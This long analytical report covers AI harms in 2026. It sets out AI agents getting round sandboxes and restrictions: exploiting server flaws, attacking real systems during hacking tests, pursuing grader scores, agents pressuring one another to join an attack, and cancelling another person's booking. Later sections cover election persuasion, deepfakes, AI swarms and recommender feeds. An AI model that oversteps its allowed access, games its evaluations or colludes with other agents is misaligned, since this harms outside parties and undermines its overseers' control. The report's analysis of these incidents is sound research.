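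Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the tip went to spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic believes Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. That may be right, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or put an innocent person under suspicion.

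In another case, Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's server for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. The model found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands there. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and, as far as it knows, involved no customer data.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some tests offline and began changing its training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new tools blocked every case in the October report in testing. This is encouraging, though the company already knew what those cases looked like.

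In *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, Rijo (2026) points out that Anthropic investigated itself and did not state how many incidents it found, how many records it reviewed or what share of runs showed the behaviour.

### How common it is

Unrequested harm has therefore happened outside test environments, but the cases don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. One of the few available rates comes from a hacking test by the British institute AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%). AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that real people and organisations were among those affected. However, AISI found no resulting real-world harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After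 Agents Access Live Systems*.

This rate is probably weak evidence of how an office assistant would behave, because the model was told to hack and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that the company's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million responses, not counting any the monitoring missed.

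Agents can also cause harm while doing ordinary errands. After an incident involving bookings at an Australian gym, the firm Aikido Security recreated the booking system with the same kinds of weakness. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 got round the booking limit in 9 of 10 runs and cancelled another member's confirmed booking in two. The system was unusually easy to exploit, so this is evidence of what an agent may do when it finds a weakness, not of how often it will find one.

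### Test design, training and motive

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four earlier incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. The prompts also did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

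Poor test design also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. SecurityWeek reports that in one of Anthropic's cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after repeatedly trying and failing to abandon its task.

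However, faulty tests cannot fully explain these actions, because models behave differently in the same test. When Anthropic recreated a faulty hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. OpenAI's sandbox had no open connection, so its agents had to break out, and the researcher who wanted statistics was not running a hacking test.

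Training probably explains some of the difference. OpenAI found that during one of its research model's training runs, the model increasingly cheated in complex ways, such as searching for hidden files or evaluation code, and that the training then reinforced this cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the correct flag. They continued in pursuit of a score because they believed that the grader would also check how they had found the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

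Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing, but found no single cause. The tendency did not increase during the training runs it examined, and adding training on good conduct reduced it.

Establishing what a model believed or wanted is harder still. In July, Anthropic explained that Claude had attacked real targets because it thought they were part of a simulation, as Claude repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. The company withdrew this explanation in September, after restarting Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run and editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model's stated belief was a poor guide to what it would do, because it acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence was clearer but behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was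 unambiguous.

The model did not necessarily want to cause harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company it recognised as real, but did so much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. The OpenAI case is less clear, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access for the group. Others refused to join in, and one that had hesitated went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Such group pressure is worrying even if no agent wants to do damage.

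### Deterrence and the developer's responsibility

Criminal penalties work by changing a person's decision. A burglar, for example, can weigh the likely gain against the chance of prison. In these cases no person considered the harmful act, so penalties had no decision of that kind to change. The researcher wanted statistics, and the threat of punishment might at most have led to more careful instructions. The AI system itself has no savings or liberty to lose. Its developer can train it to avoid certain acts, but then the law has to influence the developer.

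Developers do make decisions that the law can influence, such as how much to spend on sandboxes and monitoring. Suppose an incident causes damage $D$, the developer must pay for all of it if caught, and the chance of being caught is $q$. The developer then expects to pay only $qD$. If outsiders trace one incident in five to its source, the developer bears a fifth of the damage on average and has too little reason to prevent it. Detection in 2026 was often slow:

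| Incident | First outside action | Developer noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | 9 July | 19 July | 10 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 break-in | January | August or early September | about 7 months |

Anthropic found the last two by searching its own records. A company that never searched would have had less to disclose and, under a simple liability rule, less to pay. Bot Mutiny reports that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it. Google says the model stopped each time. Penalizing concealment, or reducing penalties for companies that disclose promptly, would weaken the incentive not to search.

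Responsibility can also be shared. An outside partner built the tests involved in Anthropic's four hacking incidents, and the set-up error was on the partner's side. Anthropic nevertheless said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", CyberScoop reported. That is a sensible way to approach fixes, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the victims.

A developer's share of the blame also depends on what it knew or should have known. Nobody at OpenAI intended to attack Hugging Face, and the flaws in the package service were previously unknown. But OpenAI ran powerful models with reduced safeguards and without its usual monitors, and it continued after staff had seen forbidden internet access. That looks closer to negligence, in the everyday rather than the legal sense, than to pure accident. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of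 the early signals. After the disclosures of 2026, other developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen an agent breaking out of a test.

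## AI used to persuade and deceive voters

Using AI to mislead voters is misuse, and the company that built the system seldom wants it. Persuasion is a normal part of democracy, and a campaign that uses a chatbot to explain its tax policy harms nobody. Persuasion becomes harmful when the messages are false or when voters don't know who is behind them.

Feeds and chatbots can also sway people without anyone planning it, but a deliberate campaign has to produce a message, show it to voters and change their minds, and the change has to last until they vote. AI helps much more with some of these steps than with others.

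| Step | What AI makes cheaper | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a message | Text, images, voices and video | Very little |
| Reaching voters | Reworded posts, fake accounts, invented reporters | Voters' attention, advertising prices, platforms' checks |
| Changing minds | Long conversations with one voter at a time | Voters have to take part |
| Lasting until the vote | Repeating the conversation | Most of the effect fades within months |

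### Producing messages

AI could write competent propaganda before ChatGPT existed. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably by Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3, an early language model, write three new articles on each topic. In December 2021 they showed 8,221 American adults a selection of the articles and asked them whether they agreed with each article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

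Among people who had read nothing on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's articles. Agreement with GPT-3's articles rose to 52.7% when it was given better instructions and a person chose the best of three attempts. These results suggest that AI could already replace most of the writer's work, though it added little persuasive force to each article. The increase of about 20 points over people who had read nothing is less informative, because people answered right after reading and many may have had no firm view on the subject.

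Propagandists may use the savings from AI to publish more. *Generative propaganda* compares the output of DC Weekly, a website in a state-backed disinformation campaign, before and after it adopted AI tools. The tools helped it publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

AI also makes repetition harder to spot. Influence campaigns often post identical text from many accounts, which gives moderators an obvious pattern to look for. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to reword messages from two American disinformation campaigns. The new versions varied in wording but kept the original meaning.

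### Reaching voters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) cites theoretical work and simulations suggesting that distribution costs and the difficulty of persuading people will limit the effect of AI-made content. AI does not make television slots cheaper or give voters more time to view that content.

Propagandists can avoid some of this cost by publishing through outlets that already have an audience. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian operation that used this tactic. According to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write fabricated news. They tried to place almost 100 stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them.

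Propagandists on social media have to get past moderation, but the former Facebook data engineer Frances Haugen points out that they can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get through. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes Haugen and also describes a newer route, influencing what chatbots tell voters. In one survey, a fifth of American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, although only 1% considered it their most credible source of election information. Groups on the left and right now study how chatbots describe candidates and advise on how to change those descriptions. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now", said Eric Wilson, who directs one of these groups. Voters who ask a chatbot about a candidate will probably read the answer, so these groups don't have to compete for their attention.

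### AI against human persuaders

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o gave little cause for alarm. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that spoken conversations with the model shifted political opinions 65% as much as conversations with a person, and that almost none of the shift remained a week later.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in text. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers told the model to move them towards a chosen position on one of 707 issues. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved average agreement by 11.76 points, compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. An older version of GPT-4o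 was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message.

Larger models were more persuasive, but size was not the main factor. Among models the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) added about 1.8 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about equal size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had refined them differently. The researchers also built a program that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 replies. It raised a small open model, which could run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A rule that applied only to the largest models would therefore miss some persuasive ones.

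Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. The most effective instruction was to give a lot of facts and evidence, but it also made some models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims do not seem to explain why the instruction worked, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

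Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, next tested AI against skilled debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
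|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still finished 4.1 points behind, mostly because the AI wrote faster. It sent 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters.

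Making more claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes in opinion, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up. The accuracy of AI persuasion may therefore depend more on developers and campaigns than on voters' ability to catch mistakes.

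In a final experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up money, though only a small sum they had just received.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. That was too blatant to escape notice, but a company could give its chatbot subtler instructions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what would happen if one did.

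Researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search and other common features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

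The researchers then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this measure could be zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect, but was a tenth of the open one.

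This is partly because the covert argument seldom came up, with basic income mentioned in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to the service. 40% of the group still never saw a mention. People were also paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the subject more chances to come up than ordinary use would.

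The covert argument was also weak even when the AI made it. Covert conversations typically contained 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in open ones. Among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was about twice as large as for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of open conversations. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for the argument received more than twice as many covert arguments, but their opinions shifted no more than other people's.

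The comparison is somewhat biased against covert persuasion, because people answered immediately after the open conversation, while covert arguments could be weeks old. Velez and colleagues therefore looked at people whose conversations had offered an opening for covert persuasion within a day of the final survey. The effect on them was almost three times the overall covert effect but less than a third of the effect of open persuasion. The fading of covert effects over time therefore explains some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

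Users in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that used stronger covert persuasion would probably lose more users.

In a less reassuring test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told it to present social media more positively to some of them. This moved opinion about five times as much as the covert argument about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. Covert slanting can therefore work when the user has already chosen the subject. But only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a voting recommendation.

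### From a conversation to an election result

The effect of a conversation on people's opinions fades over time. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

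The effect on an election is a product of several such numbers. Let $r$ be the share of voters someone reaches, $m$ the immediate change among them in percentage points, and $k$ the fraction of the change that lasts until election day. Suppose a campaign reaches 10% of voters, each conversation moves people 12 points towards its candidate, and a quarter of that lasts. Three points of change survive among those reached, and the candidate's share of the whole vote moves by

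$$r \times m \times k = 0.10 \times 12 \times 0.25 = 0.3 \text{ points.}$$

A candidate who would have lost by 49.8% to 50.2% now wins by 50.1% to 49.9%, but one who would have lost by 48% to 52% still loses. If the opponent runs the same kind of campaign and reaches 8% of voters, the gain shrinks from 0.3 points to 0.06.

With a million voters, the first campaign needs 100,000 conversations, which take 15,000 hours at nine minutes each. AI saves the campaign nearly all of that time, but voters still have to spend it. Researchers can pay people to sit through a political argument, but a campaign has to find people who will do it unpaid.

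The example probably overstates the effect of persuasion on votes. It treats 12 points on a scale of agreement as 12 points of vote share, but people may change their view of a policy without changing whom they vote for. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on polarised issues and in prominent elections than on basic income, which few politicians discuss. A campaign could partly offset these limits by talking to people just before they vote, so the effect has less time to fade.

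A company that controls a popular chatbot reaches a much larger share of voters ($r$) than any campaign. If a third of voters used a chatbot that moved their votes by 1 point, the result would shift by about 0.3 points. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if both sides had equal access to the best models, their developers could favor one side by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

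### Faked audio and video

A deepfake is an AI-made recording or image that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets in 2026. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking him. In one, according to PolitiFact, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus Christ "a radical feminist". Xinhua describes another ad in which Abdul El-Sayed, another Democratic Senate candidate, laughs at cards celebrating the attacks of 11 September 2001.

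Unlike these ads, some fakes can work without changing anyone's mind. Two days before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, automated phone calls imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. Such calls can succeed if they keep people at home, and the effect has to last only two days. False information about how or when to vote works similarly. Election officials are the obvious people to correct it, but Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, report that officials lack the resources and coordination to deal with AI.

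Chatbots may be unable to tell voters whether a recording is real. The Brennan Center, an American research and advocacy group, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that the chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. But most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material.

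Labels may not help much either. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested them on written messages and found that they did not make the messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). A label could still be useful on a deepfake, where it tells viewers that an event never happened, but only if advertisers use one. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 AI ads by May 2026, and 48% of them carried a disclaimer (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*).

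### Coordinated AI accounts

People also judge a political idea by how many others seem to support it. For example, if 10 of the 40 people in an online forum support closing a local power plant, and someone adds 30 AI-run accounts that agree with them, apparent support rises from 25% to 57%. Without winning any arguments, the accounts would make it look to a newcomer as if most people in the forum support the closure.

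In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn about such networks. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that work together and run many accounts. Older bots pasted the same text everywhere, but these accounts can convincingly imitate separate people, according to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*. The main danger is "synthetic consensus", a false impression of wide agreement that can shift real opinions and norms.

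The article is a warning by 22 researchers about the next generation of influence operations, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the capabilities it describes already exist separately. Language models can produce endless variations of one message, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated without anyone asking them to. A swarm also avoids some of the limits in Velez and colleagues' experiment. It can post wherever people already discuss politics, so it does not have to wait for a user to mention the right subject.

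Swarms still need accounts, and platforms can check who opens them. Coordination can leave traces even when every message is different. The researchers recommend looking for agreement that is statistically unlikely among independent people, and reducing the rewards platforms give for fake engagement. Goldstein and colleagues suggest looking for the fake accounts and websites behind a campaign, which works whether a person or a program wrote the text.

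### Dismissing real recordings as fake

Good fakes also help politicians who are caught in genuine recordings, because a denial becomes more believable. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. Suppose 100 damaging clips of politicians are circulating, 95 genuine and 5 fake. A voter with no way to check a clip can reasonably assume it is real. If 90 more fakes appear, there are 95 of each, and any clip the voter sees is as likely to be fake as genuine. The genuine clips are then much less convincing, even if none of the fakes fooled anyone.

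The voter in this example is being sensible, so the problem is hard to fix by teaching people to be suspicious. More suspicion protects people against fakes but also makes them less likely to believe real evidence. A recording with a known source, such as a named witness or a broadcaster that keeps the original file, should lose less credibility than an anonymous clip.

Brundage and colleagues predicted this use of AI in 2018. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that by September 2026 experts were worried that voters would start to doubt real material as well as fall for fakes. Ernesto Calvo, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that even well-informed people find it increasingly difficult to tell which videos are true. He expects AI-made content to leave voters less concerned about accuracy in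 the long run. Election results cannot show whether voters are doubting real material, because nobody counts the true recordings they ignored.

### The elections of 2024 to 2026

Experts expected trouble in the 2024 US presidential election. It "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'", with voters facing a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project put spending on AI-generated political ads in that cycle at only about $50,000.

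The November 2026 midterms were a much bigger test. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that the project's count of AI ads rose from 33 in May to at least 164 by 4 September. The count reached 220 in October. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) puts the final spending at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

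Such totals measure deception only roughly. The Wesleyan project misses ads in which nobody disclosed or noticed the use of AI, and it calls its count a minimum. But the count also includes ads that AI merely enhanced, which may not have misled anyone.

Republicans later suffered heavy losses, and Talarico won his race in Texas. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) also finds no sign that AI ads or foreign meddling changed the outcome, though experts told the broadcaster that the real harm may be deeper divisions and lost trust.

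The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one. Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and no one randomly chose which voters saw them. Many AI ads probably also replaced ordinary ones, so the extra effect of AI is the difference between the effects of the two kinds of ads. Ordinary campaign ads have small effects, so a dramatic difference is unlikely. The 0.3-point shift in the example above would be nearly impossible to detect in the results of a single election.

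### Whether the fear is overblown

Some researchers thought the alarm was excessive even before the midterms. Felix Simon titled a September 2026 article "AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet." Velez and colleagues cite him on how rarely people give chatbots an opportunity to persuade them. The sceptical case is mainly that demand for political content is limited. Voters already had more of it than they could read, and many avoid it when they can. Making it cheaper to produce does not give them a reason to pay attention. Those who do pay attention tend to have firm views, so they are the hardest to persuade.

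The evidence up to 2026 mostly supports the sceptics about AI's effect on election results. AI quickly became more persuasive, but its limited reach and durability reduced its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues, who found some of the strongest laboratory effects, agree that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for mass influence. They also doubt that many voters would choose to discuss policy with an AI for 14 minutes, the typical length of conversations in their study.

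The sceptics' argument is weaker for later elections, because AI's reach could change faster than human psychology. About two-fifths of American voters have already received election information through an AI search summary, according to the survey Xinhua cites. If people come to rely on chatbots to choose a candidate, a slanted answer would reach them just when they want advice. The argument also does not address trust, which could fall even if the election result stays the same.

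A regulator could detect covert persuasion by a popular chatbot before it affects an election, because the slant has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues recommend audits in which outsiders ask the same political questions every week and look for changes. These audits would work less well against a chatbot that slanted its answers only for certain users, and they would not detect a swarm, whose accounts may belong to no known company.

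## Political side effects of feeds and chatbots

A social media feed or a chatbot can change people's politics even if nobody uses it for persuasion. The company behind it usually wants clicks, viewing time or good ratings, so any political effect is a by-product of an objective that doesn't account for it. The best-known concern is about recommender systems, which choose and order the posts in a feed.

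### Russell's argument about feeds

Companies typically design feed algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like, because predictable users reliably click on what the feed shows them. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so a feed rewarded for clicks may learn to make its users more extreme. The consequences he lists include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO.

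This argument claims that feeds affect people's views by showing them political posts they already tend to click on. It also claims that feeds change what people want, because this makes them click more. To see the difference, suppose a feed can show someone either calm or angry political posts for 100 days. The user clicks on three calm posts a day. They click on only two angry posts a day at first, but after 20 days they have come to like them and click on five.

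| Posts shown | Clicks, days 1–20 | Clicks, days 21–100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Angry | 40 | 400 | 440 |

A system that maximises today's clicks keeps showing calm posts, while one that plans 100 days ahead shows angry posts, losing 20 clicks early on to gain 160 later. If angry posts had earned four clicks from the first day, both systems would have shown them, and the user's new taste for them would have been a side effect.

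Researchers can test whether a feed's choice of posts affects people by changing the posts at random and measuring political views. Showing that a feed was optimised to alter tastes is harder, because researchers would need evidence that users' tastes changed and that the system chose its posts because they had that effect.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change what users want in order to make them more predictable, but doubts that current feeds do. It argues that changing people is hard, so the gain would probably be tiny compared with that from showing users what they already want. The post also distinguishes new preferences from new information. A person who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its later videos without wanting anything different from before.

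A feed's audience can also become more extreme without any individual's views changing. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) gives the example of an outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away. This may look like an improvement in the recommender system's performance.

### Simulated users

The planning incentive does appear in simulations. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, represents a user's preferences at time $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$ and the chosen item as another list, $x_t$. The user gets value $u_t^{\top} x_t$ from the item, which is high when the two lists match. A system that maximises the sum of these values can raise it by finding better items or by changing $u_t$, and the usual measures of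 engagement do not distinguish between the two.

Carroll and colleagues therefore compare a user's actual preferences with $u_t^{\text{safe}}$, the preferences the user would have had without the system's influence. Their measure is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right].$$

If $D$ is large, much of the engagement exists only because the user has changed. In one simulation, a system trained to plan ahead drove users' preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted system did the same less strongly, so a company cannot remove the problem just by making its feed short-sighted.

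*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar result with political polarisation. Its system consistently learned to polarise simulated users early on, which made its later recommendations more successful. But researchers write the rules for how simulated users change, so these results show that an incentive exists, but not that real feeds have acted on it. Carroll and colleagues concede that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

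A large randomised trial on a real platform supports one part of the loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) found that a temporary campaign meant to promote social good changed what users did. The recommender system learned from this behaviour, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended, which nobody had planned. The trial concerned engagement rather than political views.

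Even if a feed is proven to change its users' preferences, the change may not be harmful. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that users often consent to having their tastes changed, as when someone hopes a music service will teach them to enjoy jazz. On this view, a feed should learn which preferences its users want to have.

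### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academic researchers worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on several field experiments testing whether which posts people see affects their politics. One, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023), replaced the usual feed with one that put the newest posts first. Another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle et al., 2023), showed people fewer posts from sources that shared their politics.

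Two later teams studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues switched X's own algorithm on or off (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026).

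| Experiment | People | Change to the feed | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on each platform | Newest posts first, three months | No detectable change |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | About a third less from like-minded sources | No measurable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | Hostile posts moved down, one week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
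| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | Hostile posts added, one week | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 | Algorithm switched on, seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 | Algorithm switched off, seven weeks | No detectable change |

(The numbers of people include the control groups.)

The 2020 studies are large, and Meta could not censor their findings, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Putting the newest posts first made people spend much less time on Facebook and Instagram. It also showed them more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. These changes may have had opposing effects. Meta also made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ordinary feed during the study, so the control group's feed differed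 slightly from the usual one.

### Moving hostile posts

To test a narrower change, Piccardi and colleagues had participants install a browser extension in the summer of 2024 that intercepted X's feed before it appeared on screen. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. Such posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

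After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the extension altered them for a week. Moving hostile posts down cut one group's exposure to them by 91%. People then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The difference of 2.11 degrees has a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06, so the effect could be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. This comparison is only about the size of the effect, as the experiment did not measure how long it lasts. People also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference was gone by the final survey.

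These results support the claim that the choice of posts affects people, and three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. The results give less support to Russell's argument about clicks. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, so a platform that wants engagement has a reason to show more politics. But hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than milder ones, and moving them had no significant effect on engagement. If that holds generally, platforms could reduce hostility at little cost to their business, though a larger study might find a small loss of engagement.

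### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The extension used a ranking designed by researchers, while Gauthier and colleagues tested the one X itself used in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between X's algorithm and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The team paid 4,965 active American users to stay on a randomly assigned setting.

Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm raised the share of people who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable from 19.6% to 25.2%. Those who switched also gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effects.

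The effect seems to come partly from whom people follow. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, whose share fell from 27% to 11%. People who switched it on began following conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on, so turning the algorithm off would not have undone its influence. This may also explain why the Meta studies found nothing, because their participants had already used Meta's algorithms for years.

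Differences between participants could also explain part of the asymmetry. Only 24% had been using the chronological feed, and that group was older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics but could not rule out differences in personality.

The lasting effect resembles what Russell worried about, since using the feed changed people's later choices. But following a new account is more like discovering a YouTube channel than acquiring a new desire. The direction of the change also fits his argument poorly, because a feed that made every user more extreme should have moved Democrats to the left. Their views barely changed, and most of the shift came from Republicans and independents.

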